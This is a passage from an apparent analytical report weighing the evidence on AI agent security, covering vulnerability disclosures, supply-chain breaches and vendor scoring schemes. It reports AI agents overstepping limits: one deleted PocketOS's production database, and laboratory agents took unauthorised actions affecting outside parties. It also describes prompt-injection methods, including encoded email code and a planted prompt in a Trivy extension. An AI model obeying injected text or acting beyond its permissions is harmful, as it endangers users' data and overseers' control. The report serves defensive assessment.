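| Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak) | Extract internal data with one email | Fixed on Microsoft's servers, 2025 | Model-level deception |
| Codex CLI (CVE-2025-59532) | Write files outside the user's project | Version 0.39.0, September 2025 | Ordinary bug |
| Cursor (CVE-2026-22708) | Run harmful code through approved commands | Version 2.3, January 2026 | Harness design error |
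| Gemini CLI (CVE-2026-12537) | Run commands in unattended jobs | Version 0.39.1, April 2026 | Design error and ordinary bug |
| Claude Code (CVE-2026-54316) | Smuggle out files and credentials | Version 2.1.163, by June 2026 | Harness design error |
| Claude for Chrome | Make the assistant read mail, documents and calendar | Disclosed July 2026 | Ordinary bug |
| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore | Steal credentials and see other agents' code and conversations | Fixed in stages, February to September 2026 | Ordinary bug |
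| Manus | Run code on the agent's server by email | Fixed, 2026 | Model-level deception |

Some of the flaws are of a kind familiar to web developers. Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, starts one of nine built-in tasks when the user clicks, but it did not check that the click came from the user. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that researchers at Manifold Security used another browser extension to forge that click. They rated the flaw's severity as high, and as critical for users who had let the assistant act without asking. The attacker doesn't have to fool the model, but must get the user to install the extension.

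Amazon's vulnerability came from an outdated way of giving credentials to programs in its cloud and from default permissions that were far too broad. SC Media's *Amazon Bedrock agent vulnerability allowed credential theft and code access* reports that Zenity Labs disclosed the problem in December 2025. Amazon replaced the outdated mechanism by February but didn't address the permissions until September, so for months customers had defaults that greatly increased the damage an attack could do.

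The Codex flaw of 2025 is harder to classify. The sandbox was supposed to confine the agent to the folder where the user had started it, but the software could take the boundary from the model's own output. It was an ordinary bug, which OpenAI fixed with a few checks in the code, but it was dangerous only because a stranger might control the model's output.

A safeguard in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, could help attackers. Users could list commands that the agent was allowed to run without asking. According to Help Net Security, an attacker could tamper with the environment in which those commands ran, so that a harmless command on the list would run the attacker's code without the user's approval.

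Another design error is in the wording of prompts. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* compares the prompts that Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI show before they open a downloaded project. In all four, the default answer is to trust the project, so a hurried developer can accept a dangerous one by pressing a single key. An earlier version of Claude Code warned that the project could run code through its helper programs and offered to disable them, but Anthropic removed that option.

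A harness can also rely on an outdated approval. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) recounts an April 2025 demonstration by Invariant Labs, in which a tool that offered a daily random fact later changed its own description. The new description led the agent to send the user's message history to the attacker through a separate WhatsApp tool. The user had already approved the WhatsApp tool, but not for this purpose.

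The clearest example of an agent being deceived is Manus, a general-purpose agent that users can connect to Gmail. It already warned users about suspicious instructions in emails. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that researchers at Salt Labs hid code in an email using an unusual encoding. Manus decoded the code and ran it before raising an alarm. The company has blocked this technique, but it is unclear what the agent would do with another encoding.

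The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, showed that when a user asks a coding agent from Anthropic or OpenAI to check whether outside code is safe, an attacker's instructions in that code can get the agent to run something malicious. The flaw is especially awkward because the industry often advertises this use, and the agent can't check the code without reading the instructions.

Another of the July findings Constantin describes involved poisoned memory. An agent's memory is text that it saves and reads again in later sessions, so an instruction that gets into it can keep working after the original email or web page is gone. This kind of attack falls into two of the categories, because the model has to accept the stranger's text and the harness has to return it later without marking its source. The file in OpenAI's workflow worked similarly within one job.

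EchoLeak crosses them as well. The email manipulated the model, but the data could leave only because the product automatically loaded content from an address that Microsoft's rules allowed. Microsoft could close that route without making the model better at resisting such emails. The same is true of most entries in the table, which is fairly encouraging for customers because a provider can often block an attack even when it can't fix the model.

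### What advisory counts measure

Anyone comparing products might be tempted to count their published flaws. OWASP's 2026 report, as Help Net Security relays it, does so for 53 projects, 28 of them coding agents. These five had the most security advisories:

| Project | Advisories |
|---|---|
| n8n, a platform for automating workflows | 57 |
| Claude Code | 22 |
| AutoGPT | 15 |
| Dify | 13 |
| Roo-Code | 11 |

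Claude Code's place on the list is partly due to how many people have examined it. In addition to Meged and Guan's work, Microsoft (2026) found that Claude Code's GitHub action could expose a workflow's secrets when it processed untrusted content. Researchers at GMO Flatt Security found that one mode of the same action didn't check whether a person or a program had triggered it, which let outsiders start jobs with their own text. CyberScoop reported that Aikido had found outsiders' text reaching the models in development tools from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and GitHub. A less popular agent with the same faults might have no advisories only because nobody had checked it.

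Companies that disclose more flaws also have higher counts. Anthropic and Google publish notices about particular versions of their coding tools, while a company that changes a hosted service without announcing it adds nothing to any list. Guan was paid for three findings, but they weren't added to any list either. Companies also group faults differently. Google's April advisory covers two separate faults but counts as one.

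SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) shows how widespread a flaw can be before anyone records it. The security company Adversa AI tested the filters meant to stop agents from running dangerous commands. Most filters compared a command's text with a list of forbidden patterns, but the program that runs the command may change the text before running it. Adversa got past the filters of ten of the eleven agents, and only Continue blocked every attempt.

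Still, some of those 57 advisories presumably describe serious faults, and a product that connects to many services has more places for faults to occur. A buyer would learn more from reading a few of the notices than from counting them. Repeated notices about the same sort of trust decision, as in Meged's three rounds, suggest a problem with the design. Unrelated bugs that the company fixed within days are much less worrying. How soon buyers can install the fixes also matters, since seven of the projects that OWASP follows release updates at least daily.

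### From possible to common

A demonstration proves that an attack can work at least once, under conditions the researcher arranged. Estimating how many customers it will harm also requires knowing how many installations are exposed, how many attackers will try it and how often the model will follow their instructions.

Only the first of these is easy to look up, and the answer is partial. Wiz's *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)* found Claude Code's action in more than 12,000 public workflows and Gemini CLI's in more than 1,000. Many of these workflows may accept text only from trusted colleagues, and the figures exclude private repositories. Wiz advises operators to assume that an attacker who controls the input will succeed, which is sensible when designing a workflow but would be a very poor way to forecast next year's thefts.

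The absence of known victims is also weak reassurance. CISA recorded no exploitation of CVE-2026-54316, but it did so on the day the catalogue published the flaw. Meged says his last method made no connection to an attacker's server and left no logs, so a company that lost secrets this way might never have found out.

Security companies can count attempted attacks in their customers' traffic. Check Point's detections of indirect injection rose about fivefold between March and May 2026 and approached 1% of the prompts it observed, according to SmarterArticles. That is a lot of hostile text if the detector is accurate. But some of the increase may come from better detection or from researchers' own tests, and detected injections often did no harm. The count also omits attacks that Check Point failed to recognise, which are the most likely to have worked.

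## Incidents in actual use

Incident reports can show how many customers have lost something, which demonstrations and detector counts can't, but only when somebody noticed the incident and wrote about it. In most of the 2026 cases with an outside attacker, the attacker stole credentials or tampered with software that the victim trusted, both of which are much older methods than prompt injection.

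### The backdoored LiteLLM packages

LiteLLM lets a program send requests to many providers' models through one interface. Several popular toolkits for building agents depend on it, so developers may have it installed without having chosen it. On 24 March 2026 an attacker published two versions containing malware on PyPI, the public library from which Python programmers install packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malware looked for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to an address that resembled one of the company's own.

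The attacker got into LiteLLM through Trivy, a free security scanner made by Aqua Security that LiteLLM used to check its code. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), the attacker took a privileged access token from Trivy's automated jobs in late February. Aqua replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some, and on 19 March the attacker used the remaining access to publish a malicious version of Trivy. Aqua contained that attack in about three hours, but the attacker returned three days later.

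*Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), explains how a compromised scanner led to compromised releases. LiteLLM had not tied the scanner to a particular version, so its build process ran the malicious one. All the steps of that process shared one environment, which also held long-lived credentials for publishing new versions. These are ordinary software engineering mistakes, and the company's fixes are standard: separate environments, short-lived credentials and fixed versions.

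Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. Help Net Security reports three hours and nearly 47,000 downloads, while LiteLLM says PyPI quarantined the packages after about 40 minutes. The security company Integrity360 says researchers at the firm FutureSearch discovered the malware 69 minutes after the first upload. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) says the firm was the first to report it to PyPI, so either the 40 minutes or the 69 must be wrong. The malware was discovered partly by luck, because it accidentally started so many copies of itself that it crashed a researcher's machine. Better-written malware might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

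The download count is a poor guide to the number of victims. Automated build systems download the same package repeatedly, while a single download on a company's build server can expose credentials for everything the company runs. Customers who used LiteLLM's cloud service or its official packaged version weren't affected. Codekeeper's *Two Alleged TeamPCP Cybercriminals Arrested in Australia After Global Supply-Chain Attacks* cites an Australian police figure of more than 1,000 potentially compromised organisations, but this covers the malicious code in Trivy and another scanner as well as LiteLLM.

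The attackers also tried to slow down the response. FutureSearch reports that hundreds of bots flooded the public discussion of the LiteLLM malware and that the owner's account, which the attackers had probably taken over, closed the discussion as "not planned". A customer who looked there for a warning could easily have concluded there was no problem.

### How hackerbot-claw was connected

The first-hand reports don't support Help Net Security's account of the LiteLLM attack, which relayed OWASP's report. Help Net Security wrote that an autonomous bot called hackerbot-claw stole LiteLLM's publishing credentials and released the two malicious versions without human direction, and that anyone who installed them also got the bot.

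On 1 March, *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026) described a week of automated attacks on GitHub projects, in which a bot stole a token with write access from a popular project. *MegaGame10418* (Boost Security Labs, 2026) identifies Trivy as the most seriously affected project and reports that the attacker used OpenClaw, an AI agent, to find targets. But Boost found that a different account, MegaGame10418, had attacked Trivy about five hours before the first bot activity in Boost's records. That account probably received the token within ten minutes.

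A Trivy maintainer concluded from audit logs that the two accounts were "likely the same attacker", but Aqua's later post-mortem found that the bot's behaviour differed from the other events. The Wiz researcher Rami McCarthy quotes this finding in his record of the attacks, *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (ramimac, 2026), and rates the claim that hackerbot-claw compromised Trivy as false. He is probably right about the theft itself, but the bot seems to have had some connection with the stolen token. Proulx (2026) reports in *20 Days Later* that on 28 February someone used the stolen account to create branches in Trivy's repository with the same unusual name the bot gave its own branches. Either the bot's operator had the token or somebody wanted to give that impression.

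The evidence about the March attacks points to a criminal group called TeamPCP. The malware in Trivy carried the group's name. Aqua says this could be a false trail, though the code also resembles the group's earlier tools. Boost Security Labs' *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* describes messages on the group's Telegram channel on the morning of 24 March that announced another large attack and hinted at a popular GitHub project. According to SOCRadar, the FBI also attributes the Trivy and LiteLLM attacks to TeamPCP, and Australian police have charged two alleged members.

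Flare's *Unmasking TeamPCP, King of Software Supply Chain Attacks* also attributes the February theft to TeamPCP, but OpenSourceMalware considers it unconfirmed whether the group operated hackerbot-claw. The bot may therefore have played some part in the February break-in. However, the malware in LiteLLM was a credential stealer, and there is no good evidence that an AI agent published it on its own.

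### A malicious connector and exposed keys

Sometimes customers install the attacker's software themselves. The package postmark-mcp connected agents to an email service through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for giving models access to tools. Help Net Security describes it as the first malicious server of this kind researchers caught in real use. Its publisher released fifteen clean versions before adding a single line of code that sent data out.

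A customer who inspected any of the first fifteen versions of postmark-mcp would have found nothing wrong. Invariant Labs' random-fact tool had already demonstrated the risk of a tool that changes after the user has approved it, and postmark-mcp exposed real users to that risk. It didn't have to deceive the model, because it could steal data while the agent used it exactly as the user wanted. Better resistance to prompt injection would not have prevented the theft. The version history doesn't show how many people used the malicious release, so the case is better evidence that the method works than of how much harm it did.

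Attackers also want API keys, which let a program use a paid service without a person logging in. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lost one in March (METR, 2026). A researcher was running agents on a personal cloud server that was supposed to require a Google login, but a fault in the control program, which an AI tool had written, silently switched the login check off.

ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* reports that for weeks nobody noticed hackers using METR's stolen keys. METR's normal work uses so many tokens that the extra use didn't stand out, and because METR wasn't paying for them, it had no natural spending limit. METR believes the attackers got none of its more sensitive data, although some sensitive model output was accessible in principle.

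A company that stores keys for many customers is a more valuable target. In May 2026 Braintrust, whose product evaluates other companies' AI systems, found that an intruder had entered a cloud account containing its customers' keys. Secure Blink (2026) reports that Braintrust told all its customers to replace their keys. This was sensible whether or not the intruder had copied any, so the number of customers warned doesn't show how many had keys stolen.

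The coding platform OpenCode reportedly exposed customers' keys in October 2026. GitGuardian's *OpenCode API Key* explains that these keys connect OpenCode to outside models and give access to its own hosted services. A thief might therefore be able to run up charges, much as METR's thieves did. The cause, number of victims and detection time have not been established, so we can't conclude from this case how well OpenCode protects its customers' keys.

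### A database deletion without an attacker

In spring 2026 an AI agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which supplies software to automotive businesses. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* reports that the agent had run into mismatched credentials during a routine task. According to the company's chief executive, it had blanket permission to run deletion commands without confirmation. Like the Replit deletion, this was a reliability failure, because no outsider had instructed the agent.

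People often count such cases as security breaches because the damage looks the same and the same staff may have to deal with it. Some surveys also ask about "agent-related incidents", a category that can include both a theft and an agent's own mistake. The remedies overlap too, since a confirmation step or a backup the agent couldn't reach would have limited the damage whether or not an attacker was involved.

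Counting PocketOS as a breach inflates estimates of how often attackers succeed. It could also lead a company to buy an injection filter, which would not have helped because there was no injected text to detect. The incident is still useful evidence of how far the damage from a single failure can spread.

### Laboratories' own agents

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases in which their agents took unauthorised actions during training or evaluation, according to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga. He says about half of the incidents reached an outside party, and he counts more than 80 such incidents in total. Fifteen outside systems, including one belonging to a security vendor, installed a malicious package from these incidents.

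The delays below come from his article, except for the Hugging Face case, which OpenAI described in its technical report of August 2026.

| Laboratory | Outside party | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face | 7 days from the end of the attack until OpenAI linked it to its agents |
| OpenAI | Services Australia, which runs the Medicare portal | 84 days until OpenAI notified Australia |
| Anthropic | Philadelphia police, who received a fabricated tip | 72 days until detection |
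| Google | Three companies | About four months until Google confirmed the breach |

These delays measure different things, so they aren't a basis for ranking the laboratories. But Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI linked it to its own agents, so the victim noticed first. Anthropic mainly blamed operational failures and faults in the harness. Because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner, its test machines had access to the live internet, while the models had been told they were in an offline simulation.

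This is poor internal security, especially from companies that know how capable their agents are. It matters to customers because the same companies run agents for them. A provider that takes weeks to notice what its own agent did might also be slow to notice that an attacker has hijacked a customer's agent. The incidents are much weaker evidence about the products, because no stranger had used text to hijack these agents, and their permissions and safeguards during training or testing may differ greatly from those of a commercial mail assistant.

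Ordinary attacks on suppliers have also affected OpenAI. An attack on TanStack, a set of software packages for web developers, reached the signing keys that let devices check whether an app really comes from OpenAI. OpenAI had to issue new certificates, which forced app updates, but it found no evidence that anyone had signed malware with the old keys or accessed user data. In November 2025 an intruder copied limited analytics data about some OpenAI customers from a supplier called Mixpanel. OpenAI says the stolen data didn't include chats or API keys. Both accounts come from OpenAI itself, though it had no reason to invent the forced updates.

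### Prompt injection in the wild

Criminals are trying prompt injection. Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper work for Datadog, one of the targets of a bot called hackerbot-claw. They say the bot was designed to attack not only conventional automated jobs but also workflows that use language models. Its operator evidently thought such workflows were common enough to be worth searching for.

The February attack on Trivy included a more direct attempt to misuse AI agents. SecurityWeek reports that two malicious versions of Trivy's extension for a popular code editor contained a long prompt, in ordinary language, aimed at AI agents already installed on developers' computers. In one version, the prompt contained instructions to collect information and publish it through the developer's own GitHub account.

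According to Stéphane Robert, these versions were available for about 34 hours, but no public repository with the expected name exists. This suggests that the attack failed, or at least didn't work as the attacker planned. An agent may have refused, few people may have installed the extension, or a victim may have deleted the repository before anyone looked.

None of the victims described above is known to have lost data because a stranger's text hijacked the model in an AI product. Such losses may still have occurred, and a handful of prominent cases can't establish a rate. Check Point's detections and Barracuda's phishing emails are evidence only of attempts, while incident reports describe harm without counting the attempts that failed. Estimating how often injection causes loss would require counts of both attempts and losses for the same group of customers.

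Recorded harm therefore falls well short of what researchers have demonstrated. They have repeatedly shown that an email or a GitHub issue can make a commercial agent disclose secrets, yet the largest documented thefts of 2026 didn't require anyone to deceive a model. Providers could reasonably cite this as evidence that their products are safer in practice than in demonstrations. The strength of that evidence depends on how many injections go unreported and whether attackers have needed them.

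### Unreported losses

Some losses probably never become public. A hijacked agent's actions look authorised in the log, so a company that later discovers a theft may be unable to tell a prompt injection from an employee's mistake. It may also have no duty to publish what it finds.

Late notification makes this worse. TechRadar notes that companies typically keep logs for 90 days. A customer notified after 84 days would then have six days to save the evidence, and one notified after four months would be too late. These delays occurred in incidents at laboratories, but a customer whose agent runs on a provider's servers depends on the provider in a similar way.

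Even professional investigators can't reconstruct what an attacker did if nobody recorded it. Kudelski Security's *Investigating Two Variants of the Trivy Supply-Chain Compromise* (2026) covers two clients affected by the Trivy attack. In an investigation that ramimac summarises, the attacker used stolen Amazon credentials to scan 24 storage areas, but the victim hadn't switched on the logs that record access to the files inside, so it could tell that an intruder had been there but not what they took. The same problem is likely to occur with prompt injection, since it occurs even with conventional theft, which investigators know well.

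However, under-reporting can't fully explain the lack of known cases. It is a better explanation for quiet data theft than for obvious damage, because fraud and the deletion of files are hard to overlook, and security companies have strong commercial reasons to publicise any injection that causes a large loss.

### Easier routes

Attackers may also not need prompt injection yet. The breach of Vercel, a company that hosts websites and apps, began with an ordinary infostealer, a program that copies saved passwords and keys from an infected computer. Trend Micro (2026) says that the infostealer compromised Context.ai, the maker of an AI tool, in February 2026 and that the intrusion lasted about two months. Trend Micro had first estimated 22 months, so early accounts of such breaches deserve some caution. The intruder could read Vercel customers' settings that were not marked as sensitive. Field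 Effect reports that Context.ai told customers it had detected and contained an intrusion in March, but Trend Micro's timeline implies that the wider attack continued after that.

Agents may make the older methods more profitable. Huntress warns that OpenClaw keeps passwords and API keys in its configuration files, where an infostealer can find them. A criminal who copies those files gets the agent's access without using prompt injection, which is less dependable, as the replayed attacks from the Gray Swan contest showed.

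If the lack of recorded losses is mainly because criminals have easier methods, they would turn to injection once companies protected their keys better, or once agents controlled something that stolen keys couldn't reach. If it is mainly because of under-reporting, the losses are already happening, and better logs should reveal them.

Published investigations keep finding stolen tokens and infected computers, which suggests that attackers use the easier routes. But many of these investigations began with a known campaign, such as TeamPCP's, so the investigators already had a good idea of how the attacker got in. A fairer test would start with thefts whose cause is unknown and count how many began with text that an agent had read.

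## Comparisons of many products

Advisories and incident reports cover only the products that somebody happened to examine or attack. A company choosing between products would rather see them all assessed in the same way. Several groups now publish such comparisons, but most compare providers' documentation, and few involve attacking the products.

### The AI Risk Quadrant

The AI Risk Quadrant (AIRQ), published in June 2026, covers 100 agents in ten classes, from coding agents to voice agents that answer customers' calls. *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026) reports that 98% of them had the lethal trifecta. Only 11% combined a large attack surface, meaning many ways for an attacker to influence the agent, with strong defences. 83% of the claimed defences had no public evidence to support them.

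Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) describes the three researchers as independent, but all of them are affiliated with Adversa AI, the company that got past the command filters of ten open-source agents. Adversa AI sells AI security, so it benefits commercially from alarming results. However, its *AIRQ Introduction* gives the weights and formulas behind the scores, so anyone can check the arithmetic.

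Each agent gets three scores:

1. Attack surface runs from 1 to 10 and combines ten factors, each worth 0 to 4 points. The heaviest are the agent's power to run tools (15% of the total) and its exposure to outside data (14%). Published evidence of attacks on that exact product can add up to two points to a factor, to a maximum of five. Any agent with the lethal trifecta scores at least 4.8 overall.
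2. Blast radius also runs from 1 to 10. Code execution and network access count for 20% each, while files, credentials, autonomous action and access to deployment systems count for 15% each.
3. Defences run from 0 to 15, with up to three points each for input filters, isolation, limits on actions, output filters and monitoring.

An agent's quadrant depends on whether its attack surface reaches 5 and its defences reach 7.

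| | Defences below 7 | Defences 7 or above |
|---|---|---|
| Attack surface 5 or above | 40% | 11% |
| Attack surface below 5 | 16% | 33% |

Help Net Security's headline is misleading because it presents only 11% of the agents as having passed. Another 33% also reached the threshold for defences, and their smaller attack surface should not count against them. The table is more worrying for the 51 agents with a large attack surface, of which only 11 (22%) had strong defences, compared with 33 of the other 49 (67%). The label "strong" is also generous, since the threshold is less than half the available points.

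Coding agents and computer agents, which control a whole desktop, had the largest attack surfaces and blast radii and the weakest defences. No computer agent scored any points for output filters. Neelou told Help Net Security that employees often adopt these tools themselves, without the review their company gives to software it buys centrally. Assistants inside office suites did better, largely because they inherit the suites' access controls. Adversa AI warns that one obscure agent can shift a class's average, so the exact order of the classes is less certain.

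### The composite score

AIRQ also combines the three scores into one. With A for attack surface, B for blast radius and D for defences, the formula is

B × (A × D/7 + 5) / (A + 5)

When D is 7, the score equals the blast radius. Weaker defences lower the score and stronger ones raise it. A higher score is supposed to be better because it represents how much capability a company can reasonably adopt given the agent's defences.

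The scores below come from three of the company's profiles, *Claude Agent Security Risks*, *Claude Cowork Agent Security Risks* and *OpenAI Codex Agent Security Risks*. Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office work on the user's own computer.

| Product | Attack surface | Blast radius | Defences | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 4.8 | 3 | 7 | 3.00 |
| Claude Cowork | 5.64 | 6.75 | 2 | 4.19 |
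| OpenAI Codex | 6.8 | 5.38 | 5 | 4.49 |

Claude has the worst composite score of the three, although it has the strongest defences, the smallest attack surface and the least power to do damage. The formula multiplies everything by the blast radius, so having less power to do damage lowers a product's score. If Anthropic cut Cowork's blast radius to 3 and changed nothing else, Cowork's score would fall from 4.19 to 1.86. Even if the change also raised its isolation score to the maximum, the composite score would be only 2.55.

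Adversa does this on purpose, to mark down products that are safe only because they can do very little. That may suit a company deciding where it can use powerful agents. But a buyer who treated the composite score as a security ranking would sometimes choose the more dangerous product, so the three separate scores are more useful.

### Scores from documents

AI models collected public documents about the 100 agents, wrote the profiles and calculated the scores, and AI reviewers then checked them. People looked at the results that the reviewers had flagged and approved the final set. Nobody attacked the agents to produce the scores, and Adversa AI's *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* states that the comparison is not a penetration test (an authorised attempt to break in) or a substitute for a customer's own evaluation.

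The Cowork profile is careless in places. Its text rates five of the six blast radius factors at the maximum, but its table gives each of them three points out of four. It also labels the composite score of 4.19 as high risk, though that score is medium under the published bands. The attack surface score of 5.64 includes no addition for published attacks, even though the profile cites successful attacks on closely related Anthropic products. This may be correct, since the rules count only attacks on the exact product, but a looser reading would have changed the score.

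The rules for evidence have a larger effect. A defence can earn three points only if outsiders can verify it, for example by reading its source code or published research. A defence that the vendor describes in detailed technical documentation can earn two, and one that the raters can only infer from the product's design can earn at most one. A product with five excellent but undocumented defences would score no more than 5 out of 15 and count as weakly defended.

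This is a reasonable rule for buyers, who can't rely on a defence they can't check. It also gives vendors a reason to publish more. But the defence score then reflects both how strong a control is and how well it is documented, so real defences may be better than the average suggests.

The 83% needs the same caution. It is the share of defence credits without "independent verification", which Neelou told Help Net Security means evidence from public sources rather than confidential vendor documents. Nobody tested those defences and found that they failed.

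Providers advertise their certificates, but Neelou and colleagues found almost no correlation between a provider's certificates and four of its agent's defences. They left out the fifth, monitoring, because full marks there require a certificate. The result is what one would expect if auditors examine the company and not the agent.

### Results that follow from the scoring rules

The 98% figure is based on what agents can do, regardless of their protections. Adversa included only products with at least two of four abilities: acting autonomously, using tools, keeping a memory and planning in several steps. It left out products that only chat. This selection made it likely that most of the agents would have the trifecta.

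The count also includes connections that users may never make. Claude's profile lists access to Gmail, Google Drive and Slack as its source of private data, although the user has to turn on each connection. So the 98% is good evidence that nearly all these products can have the trifecta, but it overstates how many customers' installations do. Neelou and colleagues go further and claim that one hostile document can compromise almost any agent in production. The Gray Swan contest only partly supports this, because every model failed at least once but the most resistant one withstood nearly all attempts.

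Neelou and colleagues also report that sandboxing cuts an agent's residual risk by a factor of about 2.6 (62%), and that isolation in a cloud service or container cuts it by a factor of about 6 (83%). They therefore say that most of the benefit comes from the first step, sandboxing.

These numbers come from Adversa's scoring model, in which a sandbox automatically improves an agent's scores, not from a count of breaches at companies with and without sandboxes. Code execution inside a sandbox adds one point to the blast radius factor, where a full command shell adds three, and isolation also earns points for defence. Adversa publishes no formula for residual risk, so outsiders can't reproduce the 2.6. Sandboxes very probably reduce the damage from an attack, but a buyer shouldn't use this number to calculate expected losses.

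The finding that tool execution explains 76% of the variation in blast radius has a similar weakness. Blast radius is mostly a list of things that tools can do, such as running code, changing files and using the network, so it is unsurprising that the two are closely related.

### As shipped and as configured

AIRQ scores every agent in its default configuration, so optional sandboxes and the stricter settings in business versions don't raise the score. This makes sense as a general rule because many customers never change the defaults, but the score may not describe the product a particular company runs.

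Cowork got no points for isolation because a feature called computer use lets the agent click and type on the user's actual desktop, outside any sandbox. Anthropic says that Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files. Apart from Cowork's own settings, the virtual machine can access only the folder that the user has selected. Both descriptions can be right because they concern different ways for the agent to act. If a customer turned off computer use and a rater then gave Cowork two points for isolation, its composite score would rise from 4.19 to 5.22 with nothing else changed.

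Customers can also make a product less safe after they buy it. Each account they connect increases the damage an attack could do, and a user who clicks "always allow" permanently removes a check. AIRQ gives any product that offers this button at most one point for limits on actions, even if the customer has disabled it.

According to Neelou and colleagues, two builds of the same platform can differ more than the averages of entire classes do. The gap is likely to be widest where customers assemble their own agents. For example, a purchasing department may approve a vendor's demonstration agent, which has sensible limits, and another team may then build an agent with different accounts, credentials and approval steps. Small changes accumulate, and after a year nobody may know everything the agent can access.

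Neelou and colleagues advise companies to score each platform twice, once as the vendor ships it and once as the company has configured it. This is good advice, though a second score based on documents would not show whether an attack works. A vendor's update can also make either score obsolete by adding a connection or changing a default without the customer doing anything.

### What developers disclose

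An academic comparison also found little public evidence. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 leading agents and draws on public information and emails with their developers. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that only four of the 30 agents have their own system card, that developers disclose no internal safety results for 25, and that there are no data from outside testing for 23. It also reports that known security incidents or concerns have been made public for only five.

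The 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy do somewhat better, but only four of them have any published safety evaluation of the agent's actions, according to the AI Agent Index website.

Almost all the agents in the Index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, which generally have system cards. The missing information is about what other companies build around these models, such as whether the harness asks for approval before sending an email. Because the agents rely on so few model families, one attack may work on many products.

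A developer that publishes no results may still have tested its product thoroughly in private. The Index also covers safety broadly, and many of the gaps it records are unrelated to attackers. It is therefore much stronger evidence that providers' claims are hard to check than that their products are insecure.

### Services open to the internet

Researchers can also scan the internet for AI services that answer requests from strangers. A scan doesn't depend on vendors' documents, and it can find customers' mistakes, such as putting a private tool on a public address. Neelou and colleagues report finding far more exposed instances of self-hosted computer agents than of other classes.

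An exposed service may not be vulnerable, because it may require a password or be public by design. Platforms for automating workflows, for example, provide web addresses where other programs can send a message to start a job. Neelou and colleagues describe flaws in such platforms that let an attacker run code without logging in and that can be reached through tens of thousands of these addresses. That figure is an estimate of possible targets, and the number of vulnerable systems depends on how many customers have installed the fix. Scans also miss agents inside a company's network, which an attacker may still reach by email.

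### The code that AI tools write

A coding agent that resists every hijacking attempt can still write insecure software. For its *2025 GenAI Code Security Report*, the security company Veracode gave more than 100 models 80 programming tasks, each with secure and insecure solutions. In 45% of cases, the code contained a flaw of the kind Veracode was looking for. Larger and newer models did no better on average, though all the models tested date from mid-2025 or earlier.

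Veracode chose tasks where a mistake was easy to make, so its result doesn't show that 45% of all AI-written code is insecure. It also didn't have programmers attempt the same tasks for comparison. In a controlled experiment, *Lost at C* (2023), Sandoval and colleagues asked 58 students to write a small program in C, some with a much older AI assistant and some without. The rate of serious security bugs was at most about 10% higher among students with the assistant than among those without. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry and colleagues, 2023), however, found that participants with an assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure.

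Researchers at Georgia Tech trace each published vulnerability back to the change that introduced it and check whether that change carries an AI tool's signature. This method captures flaws in software that people actually use, but it undercounts those introduced by AI, because many tools leave no signature and programmers can remove one. A rising count would also be hard to interpret without knowing how much more code AI tools were writing. The most useful figure would be flaws per thousand lines for AI-written and human-written code in the same projects.

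### The start of independent product testing

Buyers of antivirus software have long been able to consult laboratories that run the same attacks against competing products. Similar testing is beginning for AI, although the first tests cover filters and not the assistants and agents themselves.

In March 2026 the testing company SecureIQLab published a test plan, *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology*, under the rules of the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry body. The plan covers products that sit between users, models and data and try to block attacks. AMTSO's standard governs how testers carry out a test, but SecureIQLab alone is responsible for the plan's content, so AMTSO's name on it does not guarantee that the attacks are difficult.

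The plan groups its test scenarios by what the filters check. The first group covers what goes into the model, including direct and indirect prompt injection, disguised text and attacks in several languages. The second covers what comes out, such as leaked personal data or a harmful command. The third covers the documents the model retrieves, which may contain something an attacker planted or expose one customer's data to another.

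SecureIQLab also plans to measure how often a filter blocks legitimate work. This matters because a filter that blocks everything would get a perfect score for security. Buyers will also need the results for the same model without a filter, as they do for the filters in *AutoDojo*.

The plan excludes standalone firewalls for agents and for the Model Context Protocol. One scenario tests whether a filter can stop a manipulated model from misusing a plugin, but SecureIQLab says it won't assess the full system that coordinates an agent's work. A good result would therefore give a customer little information about whether a coding agent can leak a credential through its own harness, as Claude Code did in Meged's attacks.

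*RiskRubric Scoring Methodology* (2026), from the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance, bases its risk scores on attacks rather than documents. It began with models, and the Alliance has now extended it to agents and the servers that supply them with tools. Tests of those servers cover misuse of the tools, risks from suppliers and whether a server passes on trust that it shouldn't.

Attack-based scores would remove the main objection to AIRQ, but they would have the same limits as other controlled attacks, especially if the set of attacks stayed fixed. An antivirus laboratory can replace old malware with new samples each month. A laboratory that tests agents would need to update its attacks in the same way, preferably with an attacker that the vendors have never seen.

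## Surveys and maturity models of security practice

Even a good attack test of an AI agent doesn't measure how securely each company sets it up. One company may give the agent access to a single folder and a key that expires within an hour, while another gives the same agent a manager's password. Assessors compare such practices against maturity models, and researchers ask about them in surveys. Both methods depend heavily on what people say about their own employer.

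### How an organisation gets a level

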